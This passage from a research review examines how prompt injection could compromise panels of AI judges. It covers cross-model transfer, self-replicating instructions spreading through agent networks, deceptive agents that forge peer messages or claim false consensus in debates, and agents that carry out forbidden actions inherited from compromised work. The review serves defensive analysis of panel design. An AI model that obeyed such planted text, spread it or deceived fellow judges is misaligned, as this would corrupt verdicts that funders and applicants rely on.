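The studies also differ in their targets and in how hard the attacker tries. Subramanian tested only verdicts that were initially correct. Li, Zhang and colleagues used mostly rejected papers and let their program make 20 attempts per method before the test. A funder would need a rate measured with its own rubric and judges, against an attacker with a realistic budget.

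### Whether one text captures several judges

An applicant can't send each judge a separately tuned proposal, and so can win a plain vote through common exposure only if the text that changes A's verdict also works on B or C. A funder therefore learns more from transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was built for, than from the highest success rate against any single judge.

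Maloyan and Namiot took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. Between open models, 50.5–62.6% of the attacks worked again, compared with 22.4–35.2% from open models to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and 20.8–31.8% between those two frontier models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same range for open models, but apparently took it from Maloyan and Namiot rather than measuring it independently.

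On average, knowing that an injected text succeeded against one model hardly changes the odds that it will succeed against another. A bare command succeeded against open models 61.4% of the time overall, and 62.6% of the time when it had already succeeded against another open model. The two rates are just as close for two of the other attacks on open models. Between the frontier models, a bare command that had succeeded against one succeeded against the other 25.2% of the time, below its overall rate of 31.1%.

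That would be good for panels, because it would mean that judges don't tend to fail on the same items. But it is a little hard to believe, because models share much of their training data, and some items are surely easier to attack than others, which alone should make successful attacks cluster. Pooled averages can't settle the question, which would take item-by-item results for each pair of judges. In the same study, committees that mixed different kinds of model were harder to attack than committees of one kind, which suggests that similar judges do share weaknesses.

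An attack tuned to one model loses some of its advantage on another. The genetic search succeeded against open models 68.1% of the time, but only 58.3% of its successes carried over to a second open model. RobustJudge found that strings optimised using a model's weights transferred poorly, while a fixed mixture of simple tricks was the most effective attack against all four judges. JudgeDeceiver's 89–99% is therefore a poor predictor of how the same string would affect a panel of closed models from different companies. An applicant facing such a panel may do better with a plain text that works moderately well on every model.

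Persuasively rewritten abstracts seem able to sway models other than the one they were written for. When Li, Zhang and colleagues had a different model review the altered papers, fewer attacks succeeded, but the successful ones raised the rating by about as much as before. They had not tried to write abstracts that would work on several reviewers. An attacker could do so by scoring each version with a few different models and keeping the ones that all of them rated highly.

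## Experiments in which instructions copy themselves from agent to agent

An injected text that captures only judge A can still reach the rest of the panel if A repeats it. Suppose the foundation's panel has a final judge, D, that reads only the reports of A, B and C and never sees the applicant's file. The hidden sentence now has to make A both recommend funding and write the instruction into its report. If D obeys that instruction, the applicant has captured D too.

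The experiments on this kind of copying used agents, not judges. An agent is a language model that can also take actions such as sending messages or editing files.

### A planted document in a chain of agents

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, built small teams in which one agent opened an email, PDF or web page and the others, such as a summariser and an editor, worked on its output in turn. The planted text instructed the agent to drop its task, do a malicious one and reproduce the whole text in its output. For comparison, they also planted a version that the first agent would pass on once, without an instruction for the next agent to repeat it. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tests of scams, false content and malicious links used 360 pairings of a user's request with an attack. An attack succeeded only if the last agent in the chain produced the harmful output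 and left out the copying instruction, so that the user would notice nothing.

When every agent could read the full message history, the self-copying text succeeded more often than the version without self-copying, by about 14% with GPT-4o and 209% with GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying text's success rate was about 20% lower, because the chain broke if one agent failed to copy it. The version without self-copying rarely got past two agents.

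Copying can also make an attack less effective. Stealing data required several agents to fetch the data, pass it along and send it out. With full histories and more than three agents, the self-copying text did worse at this than the simpler version, probably because each agent had to reproduce the text as well as do its part in the theft. An injection aimed at a panel would make the same demand of judge A, which would have to write a believable review and also reproduce the instruction.

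GPT-4o was easier to attack than GPT-3.5. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model ignored the planted text (66% of failed attacks, against 9% for GPT-3.5). GPT-3.5 often tried to comply but made mistakes copying the text. A more capable model may notice attacks more often, but it also copies the text more accurately when it doesn't notice them.

Lee and Tiwari then simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs. One agent started with the planted text in place of its normal instructions. The text reached all 10 agents of the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 of the largest by about turn 11. This spread depended on how the agents recalled memories. Each agent recalled only three at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a model assigned, and the planted text contained a line that raised its own score to the maximum. Without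 that line, GPT-4o rated the text 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. The researchers also tried labelling each message with its author's name, which did little on its own.

### A picture that spread through a million agents

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used an image instead of text in *Agent Smith*. They simulated up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images and text. Each round paired the agents at random, one as questioner and one as answerer. The questioner chose an image from its album, asked about it and sent it to the answerer, which saved it in its own album. The researchers had altered one image, too slightly for a person to notice, so that any questioner holding it would choose it and both agents would then produce a harmful sentence.

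The spread follows a short equation. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the picture in round *t*, β the chance that a questioner carrying it infects a clean answerer, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it during a round. Under random pairing, the questioner in any given pair is a carrier with probability *c*, and its partner is clean with probability 1 − *c*. There is one pair for every two agents, so

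$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{\beta\, c_t (1 - c_t)}{2} - \gamma c_t$$

At the start almost everybody is clean, so 1 − *c* is close to 1 and the share grows by a nearly constant factor each round:

$$c_t \approx c_0\, e^{(\beta - 2\gamma)t/2}$$

If the attacker infects one agent out of *N*, the initial share is 1/*N*. To reach some fixed share, such as half the population, the exponential has to grow by a factor proportional to *N*, and the number of rounds this takes is

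$$T \approx \frac{2}{\beta - 2\gamma}\,\log N$$

plus a constant that depends on the target share. A single infected agent is therefore enough in a population of any size, and a larger population costs the attacker only a little more time. With perfect transmission and no loss (β = 1, γ = 0), infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. But if β is no greater than 2γ, carriers lose the picture at least as fast as they pass it on, and the infection dies out.

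Random pairing keeps early growth fast because a carrier nearly always meets an uninfected agent. If agents kept talking to the same few neighbours, carriers would soon be meeting mostly agents that were already infected. The album helps the infection spread because it lets one carrier infect several agents over many rounds, and it stores the picture itself, so no model has to reproduce it. A shorter album drops old pictures sooner, which raises γ. In one setting with 256 agents, cutting the album from ten pictures to two reduced the share of agents misbehaving in round 16 from 78% to 54%.

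In the million-agent run, nearly all the agents were producing the harmful sentence after 27 to 31 rounds. But to save computing time, Gu and colleagues had put the picture into 1,024 albums at the start, which by their formula skips about 14 rounds in the ideal case. Their smaller simulations started from a single agent, but the spread from one agent to a million is a projection.

They also tried written instructions, both as plain text and as words inside a picture, and neither infected a single agent. LLaVA-1.5 is a weak model by current standards, so this is weak evidence about whether text would spread among today's judges. The successful attack is also a poor guide to panels, because their members normally exchange text. A doctored figure in a grant proposal might compromise every judge that looked at it, but it wouldn't spread through their messages.

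### Models that refuse to pass it on

By 2026, some models recognised self-copying text as such. *Mind Viruses* tested this with chains of agents that met in pairs, exchanged messages and then kept no memory of the conversation except what they had written to files. Each time an agent started up, the software pasted one of these files into its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads first. The researchers used a search program to evolve texts that spread well, and counted an agent as infected only if its files would probably make it spread the text.

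Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. Even when the researchers put the self-spreading text into its system prompt, it refused to spread it, deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared one such message to a worm and declined to spread it, though it was less resistant when its instructions were blank. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Mind Viruses* also reports that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost totally immune, even to texts evolved to overcome the warning.

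Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones in the experiment, but this offers a panel limited reassurance because a request to favour one grant proposal looks much milder than a call for machines to rule over humans, one of the ideas tested. Haiku resisted that idea but adopted a message about loving whales. Sonnet refused because of the copying itself, whatever the message, and that kind of refusal would protect a panel better.

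Agents that stored the text in their system-prompt file infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that stored it in another file. Most failures in the second group came from agents never bringing the subject up. Agents with a coding task also spread the text less, mainly because they worked on the task and lost track of the text. Judges always have a task, so they may be poor carriers too.

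Agents that put the planted idea into their own words tended to soften it, and after several meetings little of the original might remain, so the most successful texts included an instruction to copy them word for word. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested chains of DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents that had to reproduce the text with no outside help. The first transfer was the main obstacle. Among the copies that still carried the planted text, 72–80% had the copying instruction word for word. On a panel, almost only the first transfer matters, because a text that spreads from one judge to another has already won the attacker a vote.

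### A reproduction number of 4.2

In epidemiology, the basic reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. An outbreak can grow if this number is above one. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to agents on OpenClaw, an open-source platform with more than 40,000 active installations. The attack gets an agent to write the planted text into its own configuration file, which the software loads at every restart. A trial succeeded only if the text stayed in the file, the agent ran the malicious command after restarting, and the agent then passed the text on during a routine conversation.

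Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5, and the highest of these gives the headline figure:

$$R_0 = 5 \times 0.84 = 4.2$$

Zhang and colleagues measured the success rate of 0.84 but assumed the 5, the number of other agents each agent contacts per cycle. With Kimi, the reproduction number is 2.0. The success rate counts any success within three attempts on a target, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt. The first attempt succeeded against Minimax 62% of the time, so a worm with only one attempt per contact would have a reproduction number of about 3.1 even against the most compliant model.

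The 84% combines three ways of spreading. In two, the infected agent shares a web link or recommends a software add-on, so the planted text arrives intact however many agents have passed it on. The third is more like a judge's message, because the agent has to write the text out itself. That method succeeded 96% of the time with Minimax, 31% with Kimi and 55% across all five models. The infected agent also helped the text survive by asking its target to paste back the result, comparing it word by word and sending corrections, which wouldn't normally happen on a panel.

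Zhang and colleagues also followed real chains of up to five transfers. When agents wrote the text out themselves, 74% of transfers succeeded and the average chain lasted three transfers. The wording became less authoritative along the way, so an order from a coordinator might end up as a suggestion from a peer. The spread through 40,000 agents was calculated rather than observed, and the calculation assumes that every agent runs the same model and has the same number of contacts.

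A team at the Chinese company Tencent took the epidemic analogy further in September 2026. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, wanted to explain incidents in which OpenAI's agents had coordinated through unauthorised message boards. They propose that one agent occasionally deviates by accident, others adopt its plan faster than anyone corrects them, and the group gets out of control although each agent rarely misbehaves alone. In the simplest version of their model,

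$$R_0 = d\,q$$

where *d* is the number of agents that receive the bad plan before its carrier recovers or someone stops it, and *q* is the chance that a recipient adopts it.

One experiment tested only adoption. In each of 20 scenarios, an agent took over unfinished work in which the next step was a forbidden action, and received a single instruction to continue. Four model set-ups carried out the forbidden action in 40–95% of scenarios, compared with 0–5% when they had a legitimate task. Asking for the same action directly was less effective. One DeepSeek model complied with 40% of the direct requests but carried out the action 85% of the time when it inherited the work. These percentages are rough because each scenario was run only once.

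Wu and colleagues observed no chain of infections, and they did not measure how many agents a bad plan reaches, how quickly agents recover or the reproduction number. The unfinished work given to each agent came from a modified model, but the software presented it as the agent's own history. The nearest equivalent on a panel would be a judge that has to finish a compromised colleague's draft verdict. A judge that reads a colleague's opinion and then writes its own has more opportunity to disagree. The form of the plan also mattered. When the researchers cut the history short, so that the forbidden action was usually missing, the two models they tested did harm in at most 20% of scenarios.

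### One copy is enough on a small panel

Panels of judges are much smaller than these populations. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) uses three agents and two rounds of debate, *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) uses seven judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tests nine. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), a system of AI reviewers, each agent normally speaks once per stage. These panels are too small and brief for exponential growth to develop. A reproduction number of 4.2 is meaningless for a judge that has only two colleagues and whose panel dissolves after the verdict.

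The foundation should care instead about the chance that a single copy of the instruction works. Suppose judge A is captured and each colleague independently has a 20% chance of obeying the instruction in A's message. On a three-member panel, A needs one more vote for a majority and gets it 36% of the time. On a nine-member panel, A needs four more votes and gets them about 6% of the time. The 20% is only an illustration, because none of these experiments measured the rate for judges.

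The real rate could be lower than the rates for agents. B and C have usually already read the hidden sentence in the proposal and resisted it, so they are harder targets than average. Judges are also busy writing reviews, and newer models often refuse to copy. But the rate could also be higher, because the results of Wu and colleagues suggest that a model can reject a direct request and still go along with the same thing when it appears to be work in progress.

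The format of the judges' messages may matter more than any of this. Written reasons can carry an instruction in a way that bare scores can't, particularly if the rubric asks judges to support their points with quotations from the proposal. Even an honest judge can then pass the instruction on, because if B quotes the hidden sentence in full as evidence of cheating, D receives it in B's report. B's comment should put D on guard, but the foundation would be safer if B described the sentence without reproducing it.

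If a copied instruction takes control of a final judge like D, the attacker also doesn't need a majority of the panel. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer with a final judge of this kind. It generates several reviews of a paper, and a model in the role of area chair (the person who weighs up the referees' reports at a conference) combines them into one.

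Some designs hardly separate the judges. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of risks, lists shared group-chat histories as a route for self-copying instructions, since every agent that reads the history also reads the instruction. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied a more extreme case, a simulated team of household robots in which a single call to GPT-4o-mini chose the next action for every robot. Text planted in one robot's input also affected its teammates. Giving each robot its own call reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A developer who saves money by having one model play all the judges in a single call would create the same weakness, because an instruction could reach every judge without being copied.

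Memory that lasts from one case to the next could do the most damage. *HEDGE* (2026) describes debates of up to 15 rounds among three to six agents, in which the software summarises each resolved dispute and writes the summary to memory. If the foundation kept such summaries as guidance for future proposals and A's instruction got into one, the software would copy the instruction and the judges could see it in every later case.

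*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the Morris II study, in which email assistants stored incoming messages and later retrieved them when writing new ones. It reports that, over 20 transfers, the planted text copied itself and carried out its harmful task nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

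A low success rate per case gives little protection when judges share memory. If a stored instruction had a 2% chance of changing each verdict, independently of the others, it would have about an 87% chance of changing at least one of the next 100. The 55% and 17% rates in *Mind Viruses* suggest that the system prompt is the worst place to keep lessons from past cases, because a judge is most likely to treat them as instructions there.

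## Experiments in which one compromised participant argues with the rest

Judge A can win over B and C by arguing that the proposal deserves funding, without repeating the hidden instruction. Several teams have tested this kind of influence by putting one deceptive agent into a debate and measuring how many correct answers the others abandon. In most of these experiments the researchers told or trained the agent to deceive, and the honest agents never read any injected text.

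### Early results that pointed both ways

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates among three agents. The agents answered a multiple-choice question alone, then read one another's answers and revised their own twice. The researchers gave one agent a wrong answer, told it to convince the others and reminded it each round to stick to that answer. They tried five models on 100 questions from each of four tests covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The deceptive agent also had a vote, so it needed to persuade only one other agent to get a majority.

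With GPT-3.5, discussion lowered the accuracy of the majority vote by 20 to 30 percentage points, and the share of the other agents who agreed with the deceiver rose by 28 to 40 points. Three small open models lost about 9 to 25 points of accuracy. GPT-4o did much better, with accuracy changes ranging from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, and its honest agents moved away from the deceiver's answer on all four tests. However, the same model apparently played every part in a debate, so GPT-4o may have done well partly because it argued badly for wrong answers.

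The adversary did more damage when it wrote several arguments and sent the one that another model rated most convincing. GPT-3.5 lost a further 7 points on the misconceptions test, and GPT-4o went from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 5. Warning the honest agents about a possible adversary helped most models.

Earlier that year, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) had reported a more hopeful result in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*. They gave pairs of agents 100 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, and a classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. The score of an agent set up to be harmful fell from 0.62 to 0.43 after two rounds of discussion with a safety-trained agent, compared with 0.53 for a similar agent that only reflected on its own answers. But the safety-trained agent's score rose from 0.28 to 0.36, and that of a neutral agent running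 OpenAI's text-davinci-003 rose from 0.20 to 0.67 after it talked to a harmful copy of itself.

Discussion can improve a bad participant and make a good one worse in the same conversation. The improvement may not carry over to judging, because model makers train models to refuse harmful requests, but nobody trains them to reject weak grant proposals. Even for harmful requests the evidence is mixed. Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025) found in *Amplified Vulnerabilities* that debating systems produced more harmful content than single agents, although no member was compromised.

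### One captured agent that passed for several

In *MAD-SPEAR*, Cui and Du (2025) came closer to the foundation's problem by compromising one agent with injected text. Four agents debated for three rounds. One ran DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and the other three apparently ran moonshot-v1-32k, a conventional model. Only the DeepSeek agent read the injected text.

The text made this agent argue for a wrong answer in a message that looked like several messages from different agents. The debate software pasted everything the agents wrote into one prompt and marked the start of each contribution with a stock phrase. The forgery depends on an agent being able to write its own speaker labels, which it could do here by repeating that phrase. The compromised agent made up two other agents and also claimed that many highly regarded agents shared its view with complete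 confidence. If all three honest agents had the right answer, their three-to-one majority now looked like a three-to-three tie.

The new attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 26.67% on one set of mathematics problems and from 86.67% to 46.67% on questions about logical fallacies. On the next easier set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, judging by the attack's average success rate of 56.66% across the two mathematics sets. An older attack, which only told the agent to ignore its instructions and repeat its last action, succeeded 6.67% of the time on those two sets.

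Cui and Du don't give the number of questions, but all of these accuracies are multiples of 1/15. If each set had 15 questions, the panel went from 15 right answers to 4 on the harder mathematics set and from 13 to 7 on logical fallacies. The loss of eleven is too large to be chance, though a score of 4 out of 15 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 11% and 52%. The loss of six is borderline. In another test, a panel of identical Qwen models dropped from 94% to 78% on logical fallacies, which would fit a larger set of perhaps 50 questions.

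Persuasion may not account for the whole loss either, because the attack also took away the panel's best member, DeepSeek. Without an attack, the mixed panel averaged 93.33% on the mathematics sets, which Cui and Du describe as about 56% better than a panel of four Moonshot agents. That puts the Moonshot panel at about 60%. Some of the honest agents may have failed because they no longer had DeepSeek's help.

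On the easiest mathematics set, the attack remained about as effective when only one of six agents was compromised. The five honest agents outnumbered the compromised one and its invented colleagues, so the false head count can't fully explain the result. Cui and Du attribute it to the claims of authority and confidence that accompanied the false count.

### Losing a good adviser and gaining a bad one

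*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that can distinguish the active harm a compromised agent does from the loss of an honest agent's help. Three agents debated for five rounds. Two were always honest copies of one model. The third was another honest copy, an honest outsider running a different model, or the same outsider instructed to commit to a plausible wrong answer. The outsider was gpt-oss-120b, except in the panel of very small models, where it was Gemma-2B. The researchers ran 262 hard mathematics problems and 1,319 school-level ones three times each and scored only the honest copies.

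| Honest agents and task | Accuracy before discussion | After, with a third copy | After, with an honest outsider | After, with a deceptive outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | About 44% | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | About 76% | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama-1B, school mathematics | About 42% | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

For the larger Llama model, turning the honest outsider into a deceiver lowered the score by 49 points. About 29 of those points were help the honest agents lost, and the other 20 were damage compared with a panel of three copies. For GPT-4.1 the drop was only 7 points, nearly all of it lost help. A hidden sentence that takes control of the foundation's most capable judge can therefore make the panel do worse even if B and C believe nothing that judge writes.

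At their first chance to revise, the Llama agents changed their answers 42% of the time when the outsider was honest and 44% when it was deceptive, so they apparently couldn't tell correction from deception.

Nilayam and colleagues also tested a deceiver that ran on the same model as the honest agents. On problems that every honest agent had solved at first, they counted how often at least one of those agents ended with a wrong answer. For Llama, this happened on 13.6% of the problems without a deceiver and on 30.8% with one. For GPT-4.1, the deceiver made almost no difference in mathematics (8.7% and 9.1%), but on a set of science problems the rate rose from 0.4% to 7.3%.

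The deceiver had a near-zero net effect in mathematics, but many individual answers differed depending on whether it was present. Of the honest GPT-4.1 agents' answers, 78 ended up right only without a deceiver, and the same number ended up right only with one. Honest agents sometimes talk themselves out of a correct answer, and the deceiver's presence happened to prevent this about as often as it caused an error.

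Replacing one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b lowered the rate of lost answers in all three settings, to 6.1% for the Llama panel and to 5.4% and 2.6% for the GPT-4.1 panels. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that diversity protects a panel that already contains a deceiver. That may be right, but gpt-oss-120b was one of the two agents whose answers they counted. It was also much better than Llama at these problems, so part of the improvement could come from gpt-oss-120b keeping its own correct answers, without any effect on the other honest agent.

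### An agent trained to persuade

All of these deceivers worked from instructions alone, but in *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained theirs. Their panel had three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and one attacker running the even smaller Qwen3-4B. The four agents discussed 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, for three rounds, and only the honest agents' final answers counted towards the result. Without an attacker, the honest agents got 68.9% of answers right. An untrained attacker instructed to deceive lowered this to 61.0%, and the trained one lowered it to 25.4%.

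The researchers first trained a small model on records of earlier debates to stand in for the honest agents. It correctly predicted an agent's next answer 82.7% of the time, which is close to the limit, because rerunning the real agent reproduced its answer only 84.7% of the time. They then trained the attacker against this model, rewarding messages that moved the simulated agents towards a chosen wrong option.

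In a real debate, the attacker wrote eight versions of each message and sent the one that the stand-in predicted would work best:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \hat{p}_i(w \mid a)$$

Here *a* is a candidate message, *w* is the wrong option, and *p̂ᵢ* is the predicted probability that honest agent *i* will choose *w* in the next round. This selection step lowered accuracy from 31.9% to 25.4%, but most of the total drop in accuracy came from the training.

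The attacker always backed the same wrong option before and after training, so the drop from 61.0% to 31.9% comes entirely from better wording. In one debate, the agents had to add 1, 2, 3 and 4. The attacker wrote out the addition, gave the total as 12 and announced that the group had reached a consensus. An honest agent then changed its answer from 10 to 12, saying it agreed with the calculation.

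The researchers made persuasion easier by telling one of the three honest agents to be extremely suggestible and by limiting every agent's argument to between one and three sentences, which leaves little room for checking. Still, without retraining, the attack lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 points on four other sets of questions. It also worked against several other models in a separate game in which agents try to agree on a number, although training gave the attacker no advantage there against Gemma-3-12B.

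Ju and colleagues tested whether a monitor could catch such an agent by reading the transcript. The monitor, which used the same model as the honest agents, identified the trained attacker in 13.0% of debates. In debates with no attacker, it wrongly flagged an agent 20.5% of the time. An attacker that another team had trained by a different method was less persuasive, lowering accuracy to 42.8%, and the monitor caught it more often, in 58.7% of debates.

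Three filters that hid suspicious messages from the honest agents raised accuracy under attack only to between 32% and 46%. Retraining the honest agents raised it to 68.8%. Ju and colleagues collected the agents' replies under attack and trained the agents to prefer those that matched their answers in debates without an attacker. The retrained agents also resisted the other team's attacker. However, Ju and colleagues did not train their own attacker against the retrained agents or test whether those agents would still listen to a better-informed agent, which had helped the Llama agents.

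An applicant can't train judge A, but could practise on similar judges, find an argument that persuades them and put it in the hidden text for A to use. The applicant couldn't adapt the text to what B and C said next, so it would probably be less persuasive than an attacker that takes part in the whole discussion.

### More judges and more rounds

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found in *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*) that neither adding judges nor giving them longer to talk reliably protects a debate. A single persuasive agent lowered accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Their findings closely match those of Amayuelas and colleagues, and both teams found that simple warnings failed. Ju and colleagues tried both teams' methods of picking the best of several arguments on their own panel. Accuracy fell by 11 points with one method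 and 13 with the other.

Honest agents rarely recover when given extra rounds. Amayuelas and colleagues ran debates of up to nine rounds and found that agents that had switched to the wrong answer stayed with it. In the Llama panel with a deceptive outsider, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 34.2% after one exchange and 24.4% after two, then settled at about 22%. Stopping early would have limited the damage. With the honest outsider, it would have sacrificed little of the improvement, because the Llama agents made nearly all of their gains in the first exchange.

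A judge that has been won over probably makes recovery harder, because it now argues for the wrong answer too. If A persuades B, C faces two colleagues who favour the proposal, even though the hidden sentence compromised only A. Estimates that treat each judge's chance of giving way as independent will therefore tend to understate the danger.

In debates with up to six agents, Amayuelas and colleagues found that larger panels were more accurate overall, presumably because the deceiver's own vote counted for less. But discussion still reduced accuracy by a similar proportion in larger panels, so the gain came from the voting. Ju and colleagues ran a number game that lasted up to 50 rounds. With eight honest agents, the largest group tested, the honest agents reached agreement in 55.4% of games without an attacker and 38.4% with one. That attacker only had to prevent agreement, which is easier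 than winning approval for a weak proposal.

### Why honest agents give way

The most common explanation is conformity, the tendency to side with an apparent majority. In the research that Cui and Du review, models conform more as the majority grows and as the discussion goes on, whether their own first answer was right or wrong. Uncertainty seems to play a central part. The order in which a model reads the other models' answers also matters, as do those models' identities. Ju and colleagues trained an attacker that learned, among other habits, to exploit conformity by claiming that the group had already agreed, though nobody designed it to do so.

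Counting how many agents hold each answer doesn't predict very well which agents will switch, though. In debates run by Ju and colleagues, the most common answer in one round matched an agent's answer in the next round 76.3% of the time, but only 26.6% of the time among agents that changed their answers. The stand-in, which read the arguments as well as the answers, predicted 65.5% of those changes.

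This suggests that the attacker's reasons matter, but Nilayam and colleagues concluded the opposite. They had a deceptive GPT-4.1 agent send a bare wrong answer, a confident assertion, a short rationale or an elaborate false derivation, with 100 problems for each. Honest agents lost correct answers on 7.5%, 5.4%, 5.8% and 10.0% of the problems they had first solved, respectively. The team saw no clear trend and attributes the effect to the mere presence of a committed opponent. Yet the same kind of panel lost 8.7% with no deceiver, so the attack hardly worked in any version and the experiment can't show which version works best. The comparison by Ju and colleagues is better evidence that wording matters, at least for small models, because training the attacker nearly halved the honest agents' accuracy without changing the answer it argued for.

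A deceiver may also argue more convincingly when it can look up documents. Kraidia and colleagues found that this strengthened its influence even when the documents were poor. The effect was weaker in earlier experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues, where extra material lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2 points but left GPT-3.5's slightly higher than under the original attack.

The effect of confidence is harder to isolate, because a confident agent usually also gives reasons and refuses to change its verdict. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a debate among three models with no attacker. Grok-4.20 revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its own verdict. If these citations are roughly right, a judge can mislead a panel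 just by being confident, though a model's stated reason for changing its verdict may not be the real one.

Resistance seems to come mainly from a model's tendency to keep its own first answer. Cui and Du read the agents' reasoning and found that models trained to reason at length tended to keep their initial answer after checking it repeatedly, while conventional models more often adopted the other agents' answers. With this extra checking, the panel produced roughly three times as much text under attack. Keeping a first answer is also harmful when that answer is wrong. The Llama agents that fell to 21.8% with a deceiver had reached 71.1% with an honest adviser because they readily changed their answers.

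*Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (2026) tested a team leader that consulted a misleading adviser, much as a final judge relies on A's report. The leader's prompt, the task, the number and order of the agents and even their names strongly influenced whether the leader accepted the wrong solution.

### How a captured judge differs

Most of these deceivers could not be talked out of their answers, an advantage judge A would lack. Amayuelas and colleagues reminded their deceiver of its answer every round, and Ju and colleagues fixed the attacker's answer in the software. B and C might persuade A to reconsider, particularly if the hidden sentence only asked for a high score and gave A no reason to keep defending it. A could also expose the attack by mentioning the instruction, whereas several of the deceivers were told to hide their purpose.

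B and C would differ from the honest agents too, because they have read the hidden sentence themselves. If either recognised it as an attempt to rig the review, it could warn the others, which might make A's enthusiasm look suspicious. But a judge already close to obeying the sentence might need only a little encouragement from A. None of these experiments tested either possibility, because the honest agents had no injected text to recognise or resist.

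The tasks differ as well. An agent can check another agent's arithmetic by redoing the sum, but B can't calculate whether a research team is strong or an idea is original. If uncertainty makes models conform, judges of grant proposals could be easier to sway than agents solving mathematics problems. Nilayam and colleagues kept to questions with checkable answers because on open-ended tasks it is unclear which changed answers are mistakes. A foundation could partly address this by giving the same panel the proposal with and without the hidden sentence and comparing the verdicts, repeating each version several times to allow for chance.

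## Experiments that compare discussion with plain voting

Testing whether discussion protects a panel requires comparing its verdict with the one the same judges would have reached by voting without discussion. Pai (2026), in *Blind Spots in the Guard*, came close to testing the foundation's problem from injected text to final verdict, but did not make that comparison. Pai planted text in financial, legal and general documents and gave each document to three analysts. Working alone, each analyst answered a question about the document, such as whether to sell a stock. The three then debated for three rounds. A majority vote decided the answer, unless the question was open-ended, in which case a judge model decided. In one version every analyst read the planted text, and in the other only one did.

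The debating panel followed the planted text more often than a single analyst did with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and less often with Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Gemini, the success rate of blunt commands fell from 55% with a single analyst to about 42% with the panel, and that of text written to blend into the document fell from 66% to about 41%. The size of the increase for Llama is unclear, because multiplying the single-analyst rate by Pai's largest ratio, from the same table, gives a success rate above 100%.

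When only one Gemini analyst read the planted text, 28% of the others adopted its position. None of the Llama analysts did, which is odd if Pai is right that conformity made debate harmful for that model.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, tested a wider range of attacks on debating agents, mostly running GPT-4o. They divided each attack's success rate against the debating group by its success rate against a single agent, so a ratio below one means the group did better. The ratio was 0.74 for a false document planted where an agent would look things up, and 1.05 for an instruction hidden in a file or email and intended to make the answer wrong. That instruction also caused agents to read or change files without permission 1.75 times as often in a group as alone.

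In another test, three of the five agents colluded on a wrong answer. They would have won every case under a plain majority vote, but they changed only 28.3% of the answers that the group otherwise got right. A coordinating model read the agents' final responses and wrote the group's answer instead of counting votes, and it must often have sided with the two honest agents. Only 3.3% of honest agents that started with the right answer abandoned it during the debate.

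### Why the baseline matters

Pai and Liu's team both compared a group with a single agent, so they can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of having more votes. Suppose only one of the foundation's three judges reads the hidden sentence, and that this judge is then right half the time. The other two are right 90% of the time, and all three make their mistakes independently. The probability that a plain majority is right is

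$$0.9^2 + 2(0.9)(0.1)(0.5) = 0.90$$

The panel is 40 percentage points more accurate than a lone judge who read the sentence, although the judges haven't talked to each other. If the panel had debated first and also scored 90%, the foundation might have credited the debate with the gain.

An exposure-matched baseline avoids this mistake. It is a plain vote with the same number of judges as the debating panel and the same number who read the injected text. Any remaining difference between the two comes from the discussion.

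### False passages given to some of the agents

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, compared discussion with plain voting using false information instead of injected instructions. Three copies of a model answered a question, and none, one, two or all of them also received a passage supporting a wrong answer. The prompt presented the passage as extra information and didn't warn that it might be false. No agent was instructed to deceive, and a misled agent could change its answer.

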